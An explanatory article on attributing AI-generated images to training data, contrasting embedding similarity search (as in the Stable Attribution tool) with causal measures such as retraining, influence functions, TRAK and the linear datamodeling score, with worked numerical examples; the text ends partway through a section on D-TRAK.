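# Similarity search and causal attribution: what look-alike training images show about a generated image

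## Two questions about a generated image

AI image generators learn from very large collections of captioned pictures, called training sets. Attribution is the attempt to work out which of those pictures contributed to a particular output. One approach is to search the training set for the pictures most like the output. A quite different approach is to ask what the generator would have produced without certain pictures in the training set. The search takes far less computation, and people often treat its results as if they answered the second question too.

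Stable Attribution, a web tool from February 2023, relied on that reading. Its maker, Chroma, sells a database for storing and searching embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to pictures or texts so that similar items lie close together. A user uploaded an image made with Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public code and training data, and the tool returned a set of pictures from the training set. Chroma's *Anton Teaches Packy AI Ep. 6* (2023), a notice for a podcast about the launch, described these as the training images that "most contributed" to the upload. The data-visualisation site FlowingData described the tool more modestly, as a search for the most similar images in the training data.

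Chroma openly stated the premise that joined the two descriptions. *Stable Attribution*, a post on an open-education forum, reproduces the company's explanation that the generated picture is usually new, but that because of the way training works, "the most influential images are the most visually similar ones, especially in the details".

In PC Gamer's *Put a name to the artwork behind AI art*, the magazine's hardware editor asked Stable Diffusion for a giant PC roaming the woods in search of parts to eat, then uploaded the result. The many matches included a product banner, an image from a vocational school in Spain and a lifestyle shot of a product. A search would understandably return computer adverts for a picture of a computer, but the list of matches didn't show whether Stable Diffusion would have drawn a different walking PC if it hadn't been trained on those adverts.

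People raised this doubt at the time. The forum poster looked at one example with 15 supposed sources and could see elements of some of them in the generated image, but not how the generator had used them. The post also passed on speculation that the tool was finding similar pictures rather than source pictures. Chroma admitted on its site that the first version was imperfect, and blamed a noisy training process and a training set full of errors and redundancy. The tool's creator told users there was "a lot of room for improvement", as PC Gamer noted in an update. Noise and errors might make a search return the wrong look-alikes, but these responses didn't address whether look-alikes were the right thing to search for, which was what the doubters were asking. The tool later closed, and a short farewell on its site ("we've had our time in the sun") gave no reason.

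### How a diffusion model learns and draws

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and then makes new ones by cleaning up pure noise. Its training set held 2.3 billion images, according to Willison (2022), in *31st August 2022*. The images came from the web, and their captions were mostly alt text, the short descriptions that web pages attach to images. *LAION Roars* recounts that the non-profit group LAION collected the pairs and used CLIP, a pair of networks that can score how well a picture and a text match, to keep those that matched well enough.

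One of those pairs might be a photograph of a dog on a beach with the caption "our dog at the seaside". The training program adds random noise to the photograph, like television static. The amount varies from a light grain to so much that the dog is barely visible. (Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, which greatly reduces the computation.) The network receives the noisy picture, the caption and the noise level, and predicts the noise. Because the program added the noise, it can measure the prediction's error exactly. It then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how the network responds to any input, very slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program repeats these steps many times with other pictures.

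Every picture adjusts the same weights, with none set aside for dogs or beaches, so later pictures may reinforce, alter or cancel the adjustment that the dog photograph caused. The size of the adjustment also depends on what the network can already do. If it has trained on ten thousand photographs of dogs on beaches, it will predict the noise on the next one fairly well, so the error will be small and that photograph will change the weights little.

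To generate an image, the program starts with random noise. A number called the seed determines that noise, so the same seed, prompt and settings give the same image. The network takes the noise and the user's prompt and predicts which part of its input is noise. The program removes some of the predicted noise, feeds the cleaner result back into the network, and repeats this for a few dozen rounds until a picture is left. A talk at the 2026 World's Fair of AI Engineer, a conference series for developers, still explained image generation as learning to remove noise and then starting from noise.

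The program never opens the training set while it generates an image. The finished model can run on a laptop that has never held any of the 2.3 billion images. So a generator does not work by taking bits of existing pictures and combining them, though this is a common idea and FlowingData repeated it in its note on the tool. A model can learn a few pictures so thoroughly that it redraws them almost exactly, but even then it works from its weights and not from a stored file. An output therefore comes with no record of its sources, and anyone who wants one has to reconstruct it afterwards.

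### The case for resemblance

Chroma's co-founder Anton Troynikov explained the reasoning behind the premise in a March 2023 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Chroma and Stable Attribution's Anton Troynikov on embedding and our future*. Training pushes the model towards reproducing its training pictures, and a model that reproduced them all perfectly would have the lowest possible error. The model also represents pictures as points in a smooth numerical space, so nearby points stand for similar things. Troynikov said it is then "not unreasonable" to suppose that the training pictures near an output had some influence on it.

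This is a sensible first guess, but as Troynikov pointed out in the same interview, the method took no account of generalisation, meaning whatever the model has learned from many pictures together and can apply to scenes that none of them shows. The argument would fit well if generators only reproduced their training images. It is weakest for new pictures, which are what people mainly use generators to make.

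The tool was more refined than a plain search for look-alikes. It measured similarity using the model's own representation of pictures, which can differ from what a person would notice, and Chroma adjusted that measure with information about which parts of an image the model had tied to which words. The tool ranked the results, and Troynikov called the cutoff for counting a picture as influential "an arbitrary choice". These choices affect which pictures count as similar, but a finding about similarity still does not show what the output depended on.

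Troynikov also described a more principled method: remove training images one by one, retrain the model each time, and see when the output changes. He estimated that training Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000 a run, so one run for each of 2.3 billion images would cost more than a quadrillion dollars. A small model would make the test affordable. Troynikov wanted to try the tool against one, but Chroma had not devoted the computing time to it, so Stable Attribution was released to the public with its central premise untested. He acknowledged that the results might show the critics were right.

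The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, had accidentally tested the tool by giving it photographs from his phone, including one of his children saying goodbye to friends at the front door. The matches were looser than those for generated images, but they shared recognisable elements with his photographs, such as a child turning to look over a shoulder. Troynikov reasonably answered that the tool was not meant for such images and that its results for them were "not really meaningful". Chroma had planned to screen them out by checking for Stable Diffusion's watermark, but dropped the idea because most hosted versions of the generator did not apply one. Still, the tool had found matches for photographs that Stable Diffusion's training images could not have influenced, which ought to lower confidence in its matches for generated images too.

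### Resembling an image and making a difference to it

Two questions have been running together here. Which training images resemble this one? And which training images made a difference to it?

Anyone with the training set and a measure of likeness can answer the question about resemblance for any picture, without using the generator. Answering the question about difference requires a real or estimated comparison with a generator trained without the images in question. *GUDA* (2026), a paper on tracing outputs to whole groups of training images, frames the question as how the model's behaviour would change if the group had been absent during training. The computer scientist Zheng Dai argues in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) that if removing a piece of data leaves the output the same, that piece did not affect the output, and it makes little sense to credit it.

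Researchers who build attribution tools have been careful to distinguish similarity from causation. *ProMark* (2024), which traces images through invisible watermarks in the training data, accepts that matching by similarity can give results that look right, but says that a measure of similarity "is not a causative answer" to the question of responsibility. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which concerns text rather than images, offers a similarity search over training data but states explicitly that the results show what the model represents as similar and are not a claim about training influence.

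A search also returns results even when nothing relevant is there. According to AI Engineer's *Anton Troynikov*, Troynikov warns of this in text databases, where a collection of documents about birds will still produce results for a question about fish. A cut-off can suppress the worst of these, but someone has to choose it. If we ask instead which images made a difference, the answer may be that no single one did.

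A training image that closely resembles an output may have had little effect on it, and one that did affect it may look quite different. Suppose a user asks for the Eiffel Tower at night. The training set contains thousands of photographs of that scene, many taken from the same stretch of lawn, and a search will find one that looks a great deal like the generated picture. But the others taught the model the same tower, lights and angle, so the output would probably look much the same if the top match had never been in the training set. In a case like this, the redundancy that Chroma listed among the flaws in the data is enough to make the closest match an image the output didn't depend on. The same can happen with an artist's whole body of work. MIT News, summarising coverage of research by Dai and David Gifford, reports that diffusion models can replicate an artist's style even when the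 training set left out that artist's work.

Suppose the prompt asks for a glass teapot, and the training set has many china teapots but hardly any glass ones. The model still has to draw the bright line along the rim and the way the tablecloth looks bent through the glass. It could have learned these from pictures of bottles, windows and aquariums. If all of those pictures were removed from the training set, the teapot might come out milky or opaque, so they affected the image, even though no sensible similarity measure would match an aquarium to a teapot.

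Some evidence suggests that a training picture can influence a generated image without resembling it. In *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026), the researchers labelled some animal pictures "plant" before training, then generated images from that label and tried to trace them back to the training pictures. Their method recovered both the mislabelled animals and the real plants. A mislabelled animal could affect what the model generates for "plant" without looking like the result. However, the researchers scored the method on whether it retrieved the pictures they had mislabelled, which is weaker evidence of influence than seeing the output change when those pictures are removed.

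*Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) comes nearer to that, since it studies how outputs change when the contribution of particular training data is switched off. With large training sets, the images that mattered most by this test differed from those that looked most like the output, and some of the attributions made little visual sense. The paper's explanation is that as the training set grows, removing any one piece of data changes the output less and less. When every effect is close to zero, even the top-ranked image may have had little effect, so these odd-looking results may not be hidden influences like the aquarium.

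The distinction matters in practice because people want to use the answer to decide who gets paid. Science Times' *How Stable Attribution Creates AI-Generated Art, Determines Artist?* (2023) relays Troynikov's hope that attribution could let contributors to a training set receive payment in proportion to their part in each generated image. The tool had web addresses for the pictures, often those of content-delivery servers, but seldom the names of the people who made them, so Chroma put a form on the site where visitors could supply the names. Even with a complete list of names, payments based on resemblance would be unfair, because they would go to the photographer whose picture of the Eiffel Tower happened to rank highest and not to the people who had photographed the bottles.

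## How a search over image embeddings works

A program that looks for the closest photograph of the Eiffel Tower compares embeddings rather than pixels, because two photographs taken one step apart may differ at almost every pixel. A network called an encoder turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers whose length is the same for every picture. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) gives the length as 768 numbers for its version of CLIP and 1,024 for DINOv3, an encoder that learns from images without captions.

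### From a picture to a ranked list

Before anyone submits an image, the program runs every picture in the training set through the encoder and saves the lists of numbers, or vectors, in an index that also records which picture each vector came from. With 768 numbers per picture and four bytes per number, the vectors for Stable Diffusion's 2.3 billion training images would fill about seven terabytes. When a user submits a generated image, the program runs it through the same encoder, scores the new vector against the stored ones, sorts the scores and returns the top K pictures, where K is the number of results someone chose to request.

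Comparing one image with 2.3 billion vectors is slow, so large collections usually have an approximate index. A common kind groups the stored vectors into clusters in advance, then searches only the few clusters whose centres are nearest to the new vector. This avoids most of the comparisons, but the search can miss a close match, even the closest one, if it lies just inside a skipped cluster.

The usual score is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

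cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The dot product a · b is the sum of the products of each number in a and the number in the same position in b. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

Suppose an encoder produced only three numbers per image and encoded a generated picture of a dog on a beach as the vector (2, 1, 2), which has a length of 3. The training set contains three pictures.

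| Training image | Vector | Length | Product with (2, 1, 2) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: dog on a beach | (6, 2, 3) | 7 | 12 + 2 + 6 = 20 | 20/21 ≈ 0.95 |
| B: dog on a lawn | (2, 2, 1) | 3 | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 8/9 ≈ 0.89 |
| C: parked car | (−2, 2, 1) | 3 | −4 + 2 + 2 = 0 | 0 |

The search returns A, then B, then C. B's vector is closer to the generated image's in straight-line distance (1.4, against 4.2 for A), but cosine similarity ignores length. Programs often rescale every vector to length 1 first, which makes straight-line distance and cosine similarity give the same order. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) relied on this equivalence in *Back into Plato's Cave* to search collections of up to 15 million images.

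### What CLIP keeps from a picture

The arithmetic is the same for any encoder. What counts as similar depends on how the encoder learned to assign its numbers.

Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP's image encoder and text encoder produce vectors of the same length. In a batch of four training pairs, such as a dog, a tower, a teapot and a car with their captions, the program computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, which gives 16 scores. It then adjusts both encoders to raise the four scores for real pairs and lower the 12 for mismatches, such as the dog with the teapot's caption. The actual batches had 32,768 pairs, so each contained more than a billion mismatches.

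For image i, training reduces this quantity:

loss(i) = −log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

Here s(i, j) is the cosine similarity of image i and caption j, and the sum covers every caption in the batch. The fraction acts as the probability that image i goes with its own caption, and the loss falls towards zero as that probability rises towards one. The temperature τ controls how much a small difference in similarity changes the probability. The program repeats the calculation for each caption across all the images and averages the two results.

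This loss compares images only with captions, never with other images. Two photographs of dogs end up close together because similar captions pull them towards the same place. The network only has to match each image to its caption from among those in the batch. For the photograph captioned "our dog at the seaside", the dog and the sea will usually be enough. The number of dogs, the way they face and the grain of the sand help only if another caption in the batch differs on that point. Radford and colleagues chose this easy task because a network that had to predict a caption's exact words learned to recognise objects much more slowly.

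*Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) derives the same limit from the loss. Each training step pushes an image's vector along a weighted sum of caption vectors, so training only weakly constrains how the encoder responds to visual differences that the captions don't mention. The text encoder can also lose details that a caption does mention. In tests in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), CLIP's text encoder kept 98% of the signal about colour in a sentence but only 52% of that about spatial relations. Widening the text encoder from 512 to 768 numbers didn't help.

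CLIP is therefore good at recognising subject matter, but weaker on style. Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues (2025), in *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?*, tested it on 1,521 works from the National Gallery of Art in Washington. One large version of CLIP ranked the right written summary first for 81% of the works, but the right artistic style first for only 46%. Many of the errors were between neighbouring styles, such as Impressionism and Post-Impressionism, so CLIP does detect some differences in style. But someone checking whether a generator borrowed a painter's style may get back a list of paintings of the same subject.

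CLIP models are worse at capturing finer properties. *CompoSET* (2026) tested 14 CLIP-type models on single edits to a scene, and the best scores were 52% for changes of colour, 29% for pattern and 16% for material. *CountFormer* (2025) cites earlier work by Paiss and colleagues, who found that CLIP gives weight to the words for objects in a caption but little to the numbers. *un²CLIP* (2025) lists nine kinds of visual detail that CLIP models often get wrong, including quantity, orientation, position and viewpoint.

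An object can drop out of the embedding because of where it is in the frame. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP on photographs of an object on, under or beside a piece of furniture. CLIP had to choose between captions that named one of the two things, both of them, or something else. A large version of CLIP chose correctly for 94% of the photographs with the object on the furniture, near the centre of the picture, and for 77% of those with it under or to the side. In one pair of pictures, "dog" was among the strongest concepts in the embedding when the dog was in the middle, but disappeared when the dog was at the edge. The network represented off-centre objects at an earlier stage, but lost them when it condensed everything into one vector. A similarity search may therefore rank a training image far down the list if the right dog is in the corner.

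A detail that seems lost may still be in the embedding. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested whether CLIP could match scenes of coloured shapes to the true caption rather than one with the colours swapped. It did barely better than chance. Yet a simple classifier trained on the image embeddings alone could name the colour of a given object 96% of the time, against 12% by chance, so the embeddings held some details that their match with a caption didn't reflect. An ordinary search has no such classifier. It uses a single score that combines every property, and a faint difference in one of them may hardly change that score.

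*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026), a later paper by the same group, helps explain the mixing. It found that the CLIP embedding of a scene with two objects is roughly the sum of an embedding for each object. So a generated picture of a dog next to a boat would lie somewhere between the dog pictures and the boat pictures, and could match either.

Researchers disagree about whether CLIP is fit for comparing images. *Cross the Gap* (2025) argues that CLIP's image-to-image similarities are misaligned because its training only pairs images with text, and that adding a loss which compares images reduces the problem. Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, reply that an image's similarities to enough different captions completely determine its vector, so its similarity to other images can't be arbitrary.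 They also reran a test of retrieving cats for cats and dogs for dogs, on which CLIP had done surprisingly badly. CLIP scored 87 out of 100, while DINOv2, whose training compares images directly, scored only 82. Their explanation for the errors is that a cat photograph may have so much else in common with a dog photograph that it is rightly closer to it than to another cat photograph. This seems persuasive. CLIP's scores measure a real likeness, but it may not be the one the user has in mind.

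### Another encoder, another closest match

DINO learns without captions, using two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher. The networks receive differently altered versions of the same picture, such as two crops, and training adjusts the student so that its output matches the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's, as *DiffSim* (2024) explains. Training therefore favours features that stay the same when the crop or colouring changes, whether or not a caption would mention them. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are later versions.

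These encoders are more sensitive to visual structure, and their neighbours can differ a good deal from CLIP's. *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them* (2024) describes a query for which an encoder that favours composition, such as DINOv2, may retrieve a woman standing in front of a board, while CLIP retrieves a different picture in which the woman herself looks similar. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched two large image collections for such disagreements, gathering pairs of pictures with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. A CLIP search would treat the two pictures in such a pair as nearly interchangeable, while a DINOv2 search might not return one for the other.

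Neither type of encoder is better for every search. In Herzog and Wang's retrieval tests, DINOv3 scored 91 out of 100 at finding other photographs of the same Oxford landmark, while a large CLIP model scored 57. For car models, DINOv3 scored 69, slightly behind SigLIP2, an encoder whose training combines captions with comparisons between images. DINOv3 can also be sensitive to the camera's distance from an object. *Beyond Resolution* (2026) reports a test with a computer-rendered backpack in which only that distance changed, while the angle, lighting and background stayed fixed. The similarity to the reference picture fell below 0.8 at every other distance.

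Which training image is most similar therefore depends on the encoder. Switching from CLIP to DINOv2 may put a different image at the top of the list, but it can't change what the generator learned, because training ended before the search began.

### The generator is not an input

The procedure uses an image, a collection and an encoder, but not the generator. For example, *GUDA* includes a similarity score for comparison with its own method. It scores a group of training images, such as one artist's paintings, by averaging the CLIP cosine similarity between the generated image and each picture in the group. The formula doesn't include the generator's weights, the prompt, the seed that fixed the starting noise, or anything that happened in training.

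Suppose someone searches Stable Diffusion's training set for matches to a picture of a walking computer. The picture might have come from Stable Diffusion, another company's generator, a generator that had never trained on any picture in that set, or a camera pointed at a person in a costume. If the pixels are the same, the search returns the same neighbours with the same scores. In a real case, Stable Attribution found plausible sources for Labenz's family photographs.

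Suppose that two generators produce exactly the same image, but one trained on the full collection and the other trained on everything except the picture that the search ranks first. That picture may have influenced the first generator's output, but it can't have influenced the second's. The search returns the same result in both cases, so the result can't measure influence.

If people know which generator made an image and what it trained on, a close match may well be a good clue to which training images influenced it. But that depends on how the particular generator learns, and the search provides no evidence about that.

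A search could also take its embeddings from inside the generator, as Stable Attribution did. The generator then serves only as another encoder, and it can encode any image, including a holiday photograph it had no part in making. Using its embeddings doesn't necessarily improve the results. In *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned copies of Stable Diffusion on single pictures of objects, so that they knew one picture that had influenced each output. They then searched for that picture among a million others. In their supplementary tests, embeddings from Stable Diffusion placed it in the top ten 28% of the time, compared with 34% for CLIP and 55% for DINO.

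The choice of collection can mislead as well. A search can't return a picture that isn't in its index, however much the generator learned from it. When Wang and colleagues looked for sources of ordinary Stable Diffusion images, they searched 400 million pictures, which could cover at most 17% of the 2.3 billion the generator trained on. If a company keeps its training set secret, outsiders can only search some other collection, and they will still get a full page of results even if the matches are poor.

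### Why a score is not a share

A high score does not rule out these empty matches, because the scores a search returns depend on what is in the index. Koepke and colleagues used DINOv2 to find the nearest neighbour of each of 1,024 images. When they searched only those 1,024 images, the average similarity to the nearest neighbour was 0.80, and some neighbours had nothing to do with the query because the set contained nothing closer. When they ran the same queries on about a million images, the average rose to 0.91, because a larger collection is more likely to contain something close.

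Some tools turn the scores into percentages, which look like shares of responsibility. The usual method is a softmax, the same kind of formula as in CLIP's loss:

share(i) = exp(s(i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(j)/τ)

Here s(i) is the similarity of training image i to the generated image. The shares add up to 100%, but their sizes depend on the temperature τ, which the tool's designer has to set. For the dog on the beach, scores of 0.95, 0.89 and 0 give these results:

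| Temperature | A: dog on a beach | B: dog on a lawn | C: parked car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 40% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 35% | under 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 99.8% | 0.2% | about 0% |

Every row has the same pictures and similarities. Under a revenue-sharing scheme, a photographer would earn more than twice as much at the lowest temperature as at the highest, and the picture of the parked car would get a 17% share at a temperature of 1 even though its similarity is zero.

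With a million candidates and a temperature of 1, Wang and colleagues found that the shares were almost identical for every picture. They therefore fitted the temperature, along with a cut-off that sets low shares to zero, to their fine-tuned examples. The resulting shares estimate how likely each picture is to be one they had used for fine-tuning, not how much it contributed to an ordinary image. When they applied the method to eight images from the standard Stable Diffusion, using a version of CLIP they had retrained for the purpose, the top match for each image received a share between 0.2% and 2.2%.

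The effects of training images need not add up to a fixed total, and fitting the temperature more carefully wouldn't solve that problem. *GUDA* points out that images in a group affect a model jointly, so the group's effect generally differs from the sum of its members' effects. For example, if either of two photographs would have been enough to teach the generator some detail, removing one changes nothing, but removing both removes the detail. A softmax always divides 100% among the candidates, even if the query is a phone photograph that none of them played any part in making.

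## How causal influence is defined and estimated

The softmax could give the parked car a share of the credit because the formula leaves out what the generator would have drawn without that picture. Measuring influence requires comparing the generator's output with and without the picture in its training data.

### Training the model again

The influence of a group of training images, S, on a generated image is the difference between the outputs of two models. One model is trained on the full training set, D. The other, called the counterfactual model, is trained by the same procedure on D without S. Both models receive the same prompt and starting noise.

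Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, measure that difference in two ways:

image change = d(image from the original model, image from the counterfactual model)

loss change = L(output, counterfactual model) − L(output, original model)

Here d is any measure of distance between images, such as the average squared difference between their pixels. L is the ordinary training loss on the generated image, which is the squared error in the model's noise prediction, averaged over many noise levels. If the loss change is positive, the counterfactual model reconstructs the image less well, so S helped the original model produce it.

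The starting noise has to stay the same because different noise produces a different picture even when the training set hasn't changed. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) removed a random 40% of a training set, retrained from scratch and got strikingly similar pictures from the same starting noise. So if removing a few hundred chosen images changes the picture a lot, those images probably influenced it.

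The definition leaves several choices open, and the first is the size of S. Removing a single image (a leave-one-out test) isolates that image's effect, but the effect may be too small to detect in a training set of millions. Removing K images together (a leave-K-out test) has a larger effect, but doesn't show which of the K were responsible. Wang and colleagues removed 500, 1,000 or 4,000 images from a training set of 118,287.

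The results also depend on how change is measured. In the same tests, one method found the images whose removal raised the loss most, and a different method found the images whose removal changed the pixels most.

The training seed fixes the randomness of a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the images. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) point out in *TRAK* that two runs on identical data can produce models that behave quite differently if their training seeds differ. The data can't explain such a difference, so a careful test averages over several runs.

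Even after making these choices, nobody can find the most influential group by testing every possible one. The number of ways to choose 500 images from 118,287 has about 1,400 digits, and each choice would need its own training run. Testing images one at a time needs only one run per image, but by Troynikov's figures this would cost more than a quadrillion dollars for Stable Diffusion. An approach called datamodels takes less computation. It trains models on random subsets of the data and fits a score for each training example to the results. Park and colleagues say that this can still take tens or even hundreds of thousands of training runs. Most methods therefore train one model, or a few, and estimate what retraining would have done.

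### The influence function

The standard estimate comes from statistics. Koh and Liang (2017) brought it into modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They estimate the effect of giving a training example z slightly less weight in training, then extrapolate to removing it entirely.

Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss over the N training examples:

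R(θ) = (1/N) Σₙ L(xₙ, θ)

At the minimum, the slope of R is zero in every direction. Removing z takes away its term, (1/N) L(z, θ), so the new minimum θ′ is where the slope of what remains is zero:

∇R(θ′) − (1/N) ∇L(z) = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list with one number for each weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Close to the old minimum, the slope of R grows in proportion to the distance moved. The Hessian H, a table of second derivatives, describes how quickly it grows in each direction, so ∇R(θ′) is roughly H(θ′ − θ). Substituting this gives the movement of the weights:

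θ′ − θ ≈ (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The loss on the generated image changes by its own gradient times that movement:

loss change ≈ (1/N) ∇L(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The influence function estimates how the loss on the output would change if a training image z were removed. A positive value means that the loss would rise without z, so z helped. The calculation uses only quantities from the existing model, so it doesn't require any retraining.

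A model with a single weight, θ, shows how accurate the approximation is. Suppose its loss on a number x is half the squared difference between x and θ, so that training sets θ to the average of the data. If the data are ten numbers that average 5, one of which is 14, then θ = 5. The curvature is 1 and the gradient for 14 is 5 − 14 = −9, so the formula predicts that removing 14 will lower θ by 9/10, or 0.9. The other nine numbers add up to 36, so their average is 4, and θ actually falls by 1. With a million numbers, the error would be negligible.

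Koh and Liang tested the formula on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They removed the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on one test image, one at a time, and retrained the classifier after each removal. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. But the derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum and that the loss is bowl-shaped, with only one minimum. Neither is true of a large neural network, and Park and colleagues found that the influence-function estimates available in 2023 predicted the behaviour of such networks poorly.

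### What a dot product leaves out

Koh and Liang also used a simple model to compare influence with a nearest-neighbour search. It was a logistic regression that told handwritten 1s from 7s by multiplying each pixel by a weight and turning the total into a probability. For this model, the influence of a training image x on the loss for a test image x_t is:

influence = (1/N) × (y × y_t) × e × e_t × (x_tᵀ H⁻¹ x)

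The labels y and y_t are +1 for one digit and −1 for the other. The error terms e and e_t are the probabilities that the model assigns to the wrong label for the training image and the test image. When all images have equal length, a nearest-neighbour search ranks the training images by the dot product x_t · x, which omits three factors that affect their ranking by influence.

One term in the influence formula is e, the model's error on the training image. If the model is 99% sure of the right answer, e is 0.01 and the image has little effect on the weights. When Koh and Liang left out this term, they overestimated the influence of many training images.

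Another is the label. If y and y_t have opposite signs, the influence of an otherwise identical image changes from helpful to harmful.

The dot product also omits H, which accounts for the rest of the training set. Koh and Liang describe H as measuring how strongly the other training examples resist a change in the weights. If many examples depend on a certain setting of the weights, removing one of them will hardly shift it. When Koh and Liang left H out, every training image of a 7 appeared to help with a test image of a 7, because pixel values are never negative. With H included, many of the harmful training images were 7s.

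Suppose each image has two features, the error terms all equal 1 and the labels match. The output's features are (1, 1), and H is diagonal with entries 10 and 1. The inverse of H therefore multiplies the first feature by 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged.

| Training image | Dot product with (1, 1) | Influence, before dividing by N |
|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0.2) | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 0.1 × 1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.30 |
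| B: (0.2, 1) | 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 | 0.1 × 0.2 + 1 × 1 = 1.02 |

The two vectors also have the same length, so cosine similarity doesn't distinguish the images either. But B has more than three times the influence of A, because A mostly repeats what the model would have learned anyway. The first feature might be the outline of the Eiffel Tower, which the model also learns from thousands of other photographs, and the second might be the way a tablecloth looks bent through glass, which it learns from few others.

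The error terms can reverse the order. If the model's error were 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, their influences would be 0.27 and about 0.10.

In logistic regression, the gradient of the loss on an image is its feature vector multiplied by the error and the label, with the sign reversed. Comparing gradients instead of features therefore accounts for the error and the label, but it still leaves out H, which is much harder to calculate.

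### Estimating H for a diffusion model

H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with a billion weights it has a billion billion entries and is too large to store or invert. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues, 2024) approximates H in two stages. The first stage treats the network's noise prediction as a linear function of the weights, which gives a simpler matrix called the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix.

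A method called K-FAC then handles each layer separately and replaces its part of the matrix with a combination of two much smaller matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of H has a trillion entries. K-FAC needs only two matrices of a million entries each. A variant called EK-FAC corrects some of the error that this approximation introduces.

The framework can also estimate the effect on other properties of the output by replacing the gradient of the loss with the gradient of the chosen property. Mlodozeniec and colleagues most wanted to predict the change in the probability of generating a particular image, but that is hard to compute directly, so they used the loss and similar quantities as stand-ins.

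### TRAK: compressing the gradients

TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, avoids the full matrix by compressing the gradients. They designed it for classifiers, and Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, adapted it to image generators. Their version works like this:

1. Add noise to the generated image at several levels, and compute the gradient of the model's loss with respect to every weight.
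2. Multiply that gradient by a matrix of random numbers, which compresses it to a short list φ(output), of 4,096 numbers in one of their experiments.
3. Do the same for every training image, and stack the lists into a table Φ with one row per image.
4. Multiply Φ by its own transpose to get ΦᵀΦ, a table with 4,096 rows and columns, and invert it.
5. Score each training image z as φ(output)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z).

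Random compression works because it roughly preserves the dot products between long lists, provided the compressed lists are long enough. ΦᵀΦ replaces H. Its entries are large in directions where many training images have large gradients, so its inverse gives less weight to whatever those images have in common, as the factor of 0.1 did for the tower.

To reduce the effect of the training seed, TRAK can repeat the procedure with several models, each trained on a different random subset of the data, and average the results. Park and colleagues chose subsets partly to deal with duplicate images, since some models will then have trained on only one copy. The last step in their original version sets very small scores to zero, on the assumption that most training examples have no real effect on a given result.

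### The linear datamodeling score

People tend to judge an estimator's top-ranked images by resemblance, so looking at those images is a poor way to check the estimator. Park and colleagues therefore proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which tests whether an estimator can predict the results of retraining.

They drew 100 random subsets of the training set, each half its size, and trained five models on each subset with different training seeds. For a given test example, they averaged the five models' results to get one measured value per subset. The estimator's prediction for a subset is the sum of its scores for the training examples in that subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured values. It is 1 if the estimator puts the subsets in the right order, and around 0 if its order is no better than chance.

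Suppose an estimator gives four training images, A to D, scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the tester retrains on three pairs.

| Images kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured loss on the output | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| A and C | 6 | 2 | 0.12 | 3 |
| C and D | 1 | 3 | 0.11 | 2 |

The estimator correctly picks the best pair but swaps the other two, which gives a rank correlation of 0.5.

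Retraining the 500 models takes a lot of compute, but a tester can reuse them for every output and every estimator. A leave-K-out test requires new models each time, because each estimator picks different images to remove for each output. Wang and colleagues tested 110 generated images with three values of K, so they had to retrain 330 models for each method they compared.

The LDS is much higher when the scores approximately account for H. Zheng and colleagues compared two scoring methods on images generated by a model trained on two classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs. The LDS was 4% when they scored training images by the plain dot product of their gradients with the output's gradient, and 16% when they used TRAK, which adds the stand-in for H.

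### Why a loss with no errors in it worked better

Zheng and colleagues then found by accident that TRAK worked better when they computed gradients of a quantity other than the training loss. The training loss is the squared difference between the noise the model predicts and the noise that was added. They replaced it with the squared size of the prediction alone, which doesn't depend on whether the prediction is right. This version, D-TRAK, raised the LDS from 16% to 26% on the two-class model and from 10% to 16% on one trained on all of CIFAR-10.

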